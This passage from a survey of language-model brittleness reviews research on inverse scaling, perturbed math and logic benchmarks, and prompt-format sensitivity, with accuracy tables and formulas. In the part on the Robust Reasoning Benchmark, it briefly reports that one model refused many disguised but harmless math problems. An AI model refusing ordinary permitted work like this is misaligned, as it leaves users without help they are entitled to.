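GPT-4's 98 means that it gave nearly every verb question the same answer. Its answers were already very lopsided without any examples, so the prompt worsened an existing weakness. The same examples helped GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on the verb questions rose from 59% to 78%. GPT-3.5 probably leaned towards "entailment" on these questions and GPT-4 away from it, so examples with one label would have reduced GPT-3.5's bias and increased GPT-4's. Overall, GPT-4 was harder to mislead, which doesn't fit a simple rule that stronger models take more shortcuts from the prompt.

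### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A model can also learn to associate a sentence pattern, meaning a fixed order of parts of speech, with a subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples of facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own pattern. The team then tested the models on facts written in their usual pattern and in the pattern of another subject. All figures are accuracy in percent for the instruction-tuned versions.

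| Size | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Usual pattern with antonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 42 | 90 | 53 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 90 | 75 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 93 | 84 |

Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones on paraphrases, but they lost about as much as the smallest when the pattern came from another subject. They also kept giving the original answer when antonyms changed the sentence's meaning.

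The test results are harder to interpret than they look. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague sentences, such as one stating that a place has "a fundamental association with" a country, so that the wording would not reveal the subject. The models therefore had little besides the pattern to indicate which fact was wanted, and a person might have relied on it too. The pattern was rarely enough by itself. Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but accuracy was only 13% to 24% when they filled the usual patterns with random words.

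Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompt templates from a public instruction-tuning dataset. For each question, they separated the templates that produced a right answer from those that produced a wrong one, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 69% of the time with the first group and 36% with the second. However, a prompt that closely resembles one a model got wrong is likely to fail again for many possible reasons. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on that dataset. They did not test reasoning models.

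### False statements and stray words

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how text placed before a question affects the next word. For "The capital of Germany is", the preceding text might be a false statement, "The capital of Germany is Munich", or a random word, "Calculator". They calculated how much this raised the model's score for "Munich" or "Calculator":

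Δ = score(word | with the text) − score(word | without it)

These scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. A rise of Δ in a word's logit multiplies its odds by e^Δ relative to a word whose logit hasn't changed.

In the Cerebras-GPT family, the average rise from a false statement fell from 9.69 at 111 million parameters to 2.30 at 13 billion, while the rise from a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. In terms of odds, the false answer's advantage shrank from roughly 16,000-fold to 10-fold, and the random word's grew from about 2-fold to 7-fold. The Pythia family showed the same two trends.

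Larger models therefore resist false statements better and copy stray words more, but even at 13 billion parameters, a false statement still affects them more than a stray word does. "Calculator" is such an unlikely capital that multiplying its odds by seven would seldom change the answer. Kukreja and colleagues measured scores, not accuracy, so their results don't show that larger models make more mistakes of this kind. They tested only base models with at most 13 billion parameters.

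It is useful for a model to resist a false statement that was made by mistake, but not when the task is to answer from the text, as it was for Basmov and colleagues, or to follow an unusual instruction.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Inverse scaling means performance on a task falls as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). People agreed with at least 98% of the answers in every winning task, so the questions were clear to humans.

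McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. A model may repeat a memorised phrase instead of following the instruction, imitate mistakes in its training text, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow a misleading pattern in the prompt's examples.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, replied that many of the curves turn upwards. They tested PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but on six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Their explanation is that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can do the real one.

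The table shows the five tasks for which McKenzie and colleagues also had results from GPT-4.

| Task | Sample question | PaLM, as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Fell, then rose slightly | Below chance |
| Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does he have no pet? | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
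| Into the Unknown | Which new fact would explain why Eric changed his dinner plans? | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End the sequence A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly | Fell | Mixed |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Rose | Nearly perfect |

Models can still do poorly on a task after scores begin to rise again with scale. Wei and colleagues note that the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about Memo Trap, where GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, so scale had not eliminated the tendency to repeat a familiar phrase.

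Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the decline, or reversed it at the largest size, on all four tasks where PaLM had still been getting worse with size. When the example included written reasoning, PaLM was almost perfect on Modus Tollens at every size. Instruction tuning sometimes made things worse. When asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo, larger models were more likely to correct the typo, and this trend was stronger in some of the tuned models.

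More recently, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presented tasks on which more reasoning before the answer lowers accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models did worse than smaller ones. On these problems, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. These problems are weak evidence of a general decline, because they made up 4% to 11% of each benchmark and some would turn up by chance in any large set of questions.

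## Altered mathematics and logic problems

By 2024 the best models answered most ordinary NLI questions correctly, and many of their remaining "errors" were matters of opinion. Researchers who wanted to alter questions and compare the answers turned to problems that take several steps to solve. Mathematics suits this method because each problem has one right answer, and a program can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. This leaves much less doubt about the labels than synonym swaps did.

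Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GPT-4o solved 95% of the test problems in 2024, but those problems had been public since 2021, so the model might have seen them in training.

### One problem, three changes

The table applies three common changes to a problem adapted from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*.

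| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New names and numbers | Mia picks 31 plums on Friday and 46 on Saturday. On Sunday she picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does she have? | 31 + 46 + 62 = 139 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, plus the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 |
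| New order | On Sunday Oliver picks twice as many kiwis as on Friday. He picks 58 on Saturday and 44 on Friday. How many does he have? | 190 |

The same steps solve all four versions. When the problem included the irrelevant clause, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems (GSM-Symbolic) and on a version with irrelevant clauses added (GSM-NoOp). Each prompt included eight solved examples with written reasoning. All figures are percent accuracy.

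| Model | 100 original problems | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in math problems lowered models' scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning formally. However, GPT-4o's score barely fell on the altered problems, called GSM-Symbolic, and o1-mini scored slightly higher on them than on the originals.

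Some of the larger drops could be due to chance, because there are only 100 original problems. Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on these, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its GSM-Symbolic score. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, and one did significantly better. Models still showed a weak overall tendency to do worse.

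Two of those four significant results may be reporting errors. The base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same GSM-Symbolic scores and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions, although the base and tuned scores on the original problems differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original problems as exact. They accept that the drops in score are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reply that a model that understood a problem would solve every version of it.

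Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and took into account that some templates are harder than others:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × v + u

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *v* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u* adjusts for the template's difficulty. The constant *a* sets the general level of accuracy, and a negative *b* means the model does worse on new versions. The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, compared with about one expected by chance.

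The new problems also tend to contain larger numbers. For example, one original problem has 62 toys, but its template allows only numbers from 100 to 500. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions were arithmetically correct on GSM8K, compared with 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, so arithmetic errors probably explain only part of this model's eight-point drop.

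A few small models from 2023 and 2024 therefore seemed to depend on the original wording or numbers. The rerun included only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how larger or newer models behave.

### Irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems, and that every drop was statistically significant. GPT-4o lost 32 points and o1-preview lost 19.

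Some of the errors are clear. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 now, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90. Other clauses are more debatable, because a reader might assume the small kiwis were mentioned because they should be left out.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. With all the clauses, the drop was almost the same as in the 2024 study. With only those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, which could be due to chance.

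This suggests that ambiguous clauses cause much of the drop. It doesn't show that models have improved since 2024, because the GPT-4o in this test was the August 2024 release. But the filter was strict enough to remove a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which most people would probably ignore and which resembles the remark that misled o1-preview. Removing every clause that one model labels ambiguous may also remove the ones most likely to confuse other models. Human scores on the same questions would help settle this, but neither study collected any.

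*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) provides better evidence of progress. It applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker version of GPT-4o, was the only model whose performance collapsed when the problems included distracting material.

### The order of the facts

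Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used logic problems with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz". A model had to prove a conclusion step by step, and a single invalid step made the answer wrong. The researchers varied how closely the order of the rules matched the order in which the proof uses them:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of rules that appear in the same order as in the proof, and D is the number that appear in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means the rules are in proof order, and −1 means they are in reverse order. The table shows percent accuracy on proofs that need 12 rules.

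| Model | Proof order (τ = 1) | Mixed order (τ = 0) | Reverse order (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Models often used the rules in the order given. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes invented a fact to make it apply.

Reordering the sentences in grade-school math problems also made them harder for models. On 220 GSM8K problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws 50 twenty-dollar bills, loses 10 on the way home and spends half of the rest. He then triples his money and changes it into five-dollar bills, getting 240. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last, and all four models tested got it wrong. One subtracted the 10 bills at the end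 and answered 290.

People could easily make the same mistake, since avoiding it requires noticing that the last sentence describes an earlier event. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred some orders to others, and argue that order has little effect on human accuracy in simple logic, but they did not test people on the problems in their test. They also searched for reorderings that made a model fail and included some of them in the test, which probably exaggerates the drop, much as building ANLI from model mistakes did.

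### Changed rules and changed methods

Some tests change the rules of a familiar task. Addition in base 9, for example, takes the same steps as in base 10, but 27 + 62 equals 100. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks with changed rules. It found that the models did much worse than on the ordinary versions, though usually better than chance. Asking them to reason step by step did not close the gap.

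GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it had understood the new rules, so misunderstanding them doesn't explain its errors. But a person who has spent years adding in base 10 would probably also make more mistakes in base 9. The gap may therefore partly reflect lack of practice, and the finding applies only to models from 2023.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated edits that keep a problem's solution method from edits that change it. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and made both kinds of edit to each one, changing as few words as possible.

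In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen to speak, and the task is to find the probability that all three are sitting together. There are 120 possible groups of three, and ten of them consist of people sitting together, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker is in the middle in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited problem wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by ignoring the order and answering 1/12.

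The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

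When the edits left the solution method unchanged, the three reasoning models lost at most 1.4 points, and the next three lost five or six. MetaMath's larger drop looks like memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but 5% of those from the test set, and its score on the training-set problems fell to 7% after the edits.

When edits changed the method needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models lost 14 to 16 points and GPT-4o lost 28. These edits make the problems harder by design, and there are no human scores for comparison, so the drop alone does not measure brittleness. The types of mistake are more informative. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer fit. If the same share held for all its errors, these mistakes would account for roughly half of its drop, but 20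 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped models with some of the problems altered to require a new method, but misled them on others. The net gain was under five points for most models.

### Reasoning models on disguised problems

The results for edits that leave the solution method unchanged suggest that reasoning models could largely handle changed numbers by early 2025, although results on other tests conflict with this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such test, RoR-Bench, on which changing the numbers clearly lowered reasoning models' scores. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also lists examples of altered olympiad-style problems on which leading models did worse. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures still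 occur but not how common they are.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text of problems from AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some of the changes reverse the order of the sentences or words, some mix two problems together word by word, and some write the text in a zigzag. The prompt explains the change, and the model has to recover the original problem and then solve it.

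GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected by the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised problems, which makes it less useful on them but isn't evidence of poor reasoning. The five open-weight reasoning models did worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Unscrambling a zigzag is extra work, even though Golikov and colleagues consider the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper. The open models' losses therefore combine trouble with decoding and with reasoning.

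Researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open models from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters did worse on that last problem after solving the others, so greater size did not remove this weakness.

### Logic puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, generated puzzles whose length and structure they could control. Each clue states that at least one of two things is true, and the model decides whether all the clues can hold together. Here is a small impossible puzzle:

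- A is true or B is true.
- A is true or B is false.
- A is false or C is true.
- A is false or C is false.

If A is false, the first clue makes B true, and the second then requires A to be true. If A is true, the third clue makes C true, and the fourth then requires A to be false. A puzzle of this type is impossible exactly when some statement implies its own negation and the negation implies the statement. The table gives the percentage of impossible puzzles that each model recognised as impossible.

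| Model | 5 clues | 20 clues | 50 clues | 100 clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100.0 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.7 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.3 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 98.3 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83.3 | 41.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 |

Llama, the only non-reasoning model of these, called 88% of the impossible puzzles possible. It also called every puzzle of one solvable kind with ten clues possible, which gave it a perfect score there, but it found a valid solution to only 1.7% of them. It did well only where its default answer was right, as did the older models that answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS.

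Long puzzles are harder for people too, so the decline from left to right is not brittleness. Changes that leave the logic intact are a better test. Shuffling the clues significantly lowered accuracy on three of the four main kinds of puzzle and significantly raised it on the other. Adding irrelevant clues lowered accuracy on three of the four kinds. Whether the clues described teams, doors or lights made little difference, as long as each followed a fixed sentence pattern.

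When another model rewrote each clue as a short passage in a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. But a person would also find it harder to extract the logic from a story, and an automatic check may have missed some rewrites that changed a clue's meaning. The effect of clue order is therefore the clearer sign of brittleness. Order still mattered in 2026 for open reasoning models of up to 120 billion parameters, but Es-sebbani and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models.

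## Sensitivity to the wording and format of the prompt

Besides the question, a prompt has an instruction, a layout and often some solved examples. Changing any of these can change the model's answer even when the question stays the same.

Fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT mostly avoided this problem. Their test questions have the same layout as their training data, they need no instruction, and their output layer scores each label directly, so the label's name has no effect. When fine-tuning is repeated from different random starts, accuracy typically has a standard deviation of less than one point, as Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) note in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. A prompted model predicts the next word of a text, and anything in that text can affect the prediction. The table gives an example of each kind of change.

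| Part of the prompt | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Select the correct answer" becomes "Choose the most fitting response" |
| Layout | The options start with "[A]" instead of "A)", or a line break replaces a space |
| Order of the solved examples | The negative film review comes before the positive one |
| Order of the answer options | The right answer moves from A to C |
| Answer words | The model has to write "good" instead of "Positive" |

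The order of options matters because a model may favour one letter regardless of which answer it labels. One remedy, PriDe, shuffles the options in a few questions to estimate how strongly the model favours each letter, then corrects for that preference in its answers to the other questions.

### Preferred answers and how to correct for them

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability to a bias towards certain answers. The 2.7-billion-parameter version tended to choose labels that were common among the prompt's examples, and especially labels near the end. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. GPT-3 was also biased towards words common in ordinary text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often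 as "artist".

Such preferences can outweigh the content of the question. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with one negative and one positive review as examples, but swapping the order of the two reviews lowered its score to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

To measure the preference, Tony Zhao and colleagues replaced the test question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". A model with no preference would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for a real question by its probability for the meaningless input:

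q(label) = p(label) / p₀(label)

Here p is a label's probability for the real question and p₀ is its probability for "N/A". The model's answer is the label with the highest q. Suppose GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability of 55% and "Negative" 45% for a review. It would answer "Positive" without the correction, but the corrected scores are 0.55 / 0.618 ≈ 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 ≈ 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". A review now needs a "Positive" probability above 61.8% to count as positive.

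With four examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy in sorting news articles by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On RTE, accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 60.4%, and the standard deviation was still 8.1 points. The shifted threshold that raised MT-NLG's score on HANS works on a similar principle.

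### The order of the examples

Lu and colleagues tested the order of examples more systematically. They ran GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on five sets of four examples, with each set in all 24 possible orders. They could afford only 12 orders of two sets for the largest GPT-3 model. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation after the ±.

| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective sentence | News topics |
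|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 50.8 ± 11.9 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 | 77.6 ± 7.3 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 72.9 ± 4.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 85.1 ± 1.7 |

The order barely affected the largest model's score on film reviews, but its score on the second task still varied widely. The smallest GPT-2 had the lowest deviation on the second task, though it scored no better than chance.

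No order of the examples in the prompt worked well for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Across all 24 orders, the correlation between the scores of the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was only 0.05. Adding examples raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders. Bad orders usually made a model give one label far too often, but correcting for this left much of the variation. *Order Matters* (2025), which separates the effect of order from the choice of examples, also reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

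### Formatting and paraphrases

Formatting can matter as much as order. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied formatting details that leave the meaning unchanged, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The largest difference they found between formats was 76 accuracy points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Typical differences were smaller, but sensitivity remained in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and with more examples in the prompt. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so comparing models on a single format can favour one by accident.

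Rewording the instruction can have the same effect. Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 6.5 million questions, in *State of What Art?* (2024). Paraphrasing an instruction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Sadrieh also cites *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts. The larger model scored 45 points higher on its best prompt than on its worst.

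Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, measured how often a model's answers agree when the instructions are reworded. They had GPT-4 write ten versions of the instructions for each of 56 tasks and judge whether each pair of answers to the same question matched. GPT-4's own answers matched in 83.0% of pairs, ChatGPT's in 81.3%, Vicuna-13B's in 79.6% and Vicuna-7B's in 64.9%.

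These rates measure consistency, not accuracy. Vicuna-13B was almost as consistent as GPT-4, but its answers shared less than half as much wording with the reference answers as GPT-4's did. Some tasks asked for a title or summary, where two different answers can both be good, so not every mismatch is a failure.

### Is the sensitivity a product of the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have mistaken a fault in their scoring for a fault in the models. For multiple-choice questions, many studies don't let the model write an answer, but compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word and count the highest as the model's choice. If the prompt asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option B", the next word should be "I", and the probabilities of the letters may mean little. For open questions, some studies count the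 words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the results with the usual rules and again with a language model that judged whether each written answer matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the usual rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under those rules and half a point with the language model as judge.

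They also compared the model rankings that each template produced. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means every template gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The last column gives the share of questions that one model got right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. It comes from a separate check in which three students marked that model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

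| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual rules | Rank correlation, judge | Same result with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

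The MATH results support the argument particularly well. The usual scoring rules for MATH recognise equivalent formulas, and they produced rankings as stable as the judge's. Newer training doesn't explain the stability either, because the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, from 14.1 points to 1.8. Overall, the students' marks also agreed closely with the judge's.

But the last column weakens the conclusion that the models themselves are stable. Across all six benchmarks, only 73% of questions had the same result with every template. Hua and colleagues treat this as high agreement, but for about one question in four, whether the model was right depended on the template. Gemma 2's result changed on 7 of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions, but its average stayed close to 90% because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

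The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain these changes. In MATH, however, each template came with different solved examples as well as different wording.

Sadrieh also found, in four models from two families, that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, the particular combination of template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual questions, and for over 70% on ANLI. Hua and colleagues are therefore right that poor scoring exaggerates the changes in average accuracy, but better scoring doesn't make the answers to individual questions stable.

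Other results also don't depend on comparing the probabilities of answer letters. Yukun Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether pairs of answers matched, and 17% of GPT-4's pairs still didn't. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 four solved examples and had it write out missing facts. Half of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter should have.

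### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and had them write the letter of their answer. For each kind of change to the prompt, the table gives the average drop in accuracy, in points, from the original prompt to the worst version. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

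| Model | Padding | Paraphrase | Typos and spacing within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Paraphrases barely affected any model except GPT-5. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding about averages, though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. Padding lowered the scores of several open models much more. Some of that loss could be a scoring problem if the extra quotation marks led a model to write its answer in an unexpected form. The drops also overstate the typical effect because each is for the worst change in its group.

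Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt:

brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

V_item measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. V_prompt measures how often the result changes between versions of the same question. It is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across questions, where *p* is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. This value is 0 if the result never changes and 0.25 if the model is right half the time. The brittleness score was about one half for most of the open models and more than one quarter for the commercial ones. Each version was run only once, so some of V_prompt may be ordinary randomness.

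A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though two models with similar scores swapping places is enough to change the ranking.

A recent model can also show the bias toward one answer seen in older models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. About half did. The model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and scored 53.9% when the prompt included solved examples. When the prompt contained only the rule, the clause and the question, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and scored 92.9%. This is one task and one prompt format, but a 39-point difference in a leading 2026 model suggests that the problem persists.

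Reasoning before answering has not reliably made models less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) used models to judge whether recorded actions had carried out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's judgements more stable when the instruction was reworded, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable.

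### Why prompts with the same meaning give different answers

Inside a model, each layer turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined how far apart these lists are for two prompts with the same meaning. They derived an approximate limit on how much the probability of the right answer can differ between the two:

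|Δ log π| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here π is the probability of the correct next word, and Δ log π is the difference in log π between the two prompts. The term ‖Δh‖ is the distance between their hidden states, and ‖g‖ measures how strongly a small change in the hidden state affects log π. If the hidden states were almost identical, the answers would have to be almost identical too.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance instead grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. ResNet, an image classifier, mostly did the opposite, moving images of the same class closer together. Forcing the two hidden states to be equal at one layer made the language model less sensitive, as expected, since the later layers then start from the same numbers.

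This explains how the answers can differ, but not why they differ in a particular case, because a high limit allows a large difference without requiring one. The comparison with ResNet is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's lists to a length of 1, and two such lists can never be more than 2 apart, so they can't have scaled Llama's the same way. Part of the growth may come from larger numbers in the later layers.

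They also found that the template usually influenced the raw score of the right answer more than the question did. This is partly to be expected from Hua and colleagues' argument, because the template determines what kind of word should come next. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models.

### Training for consistency

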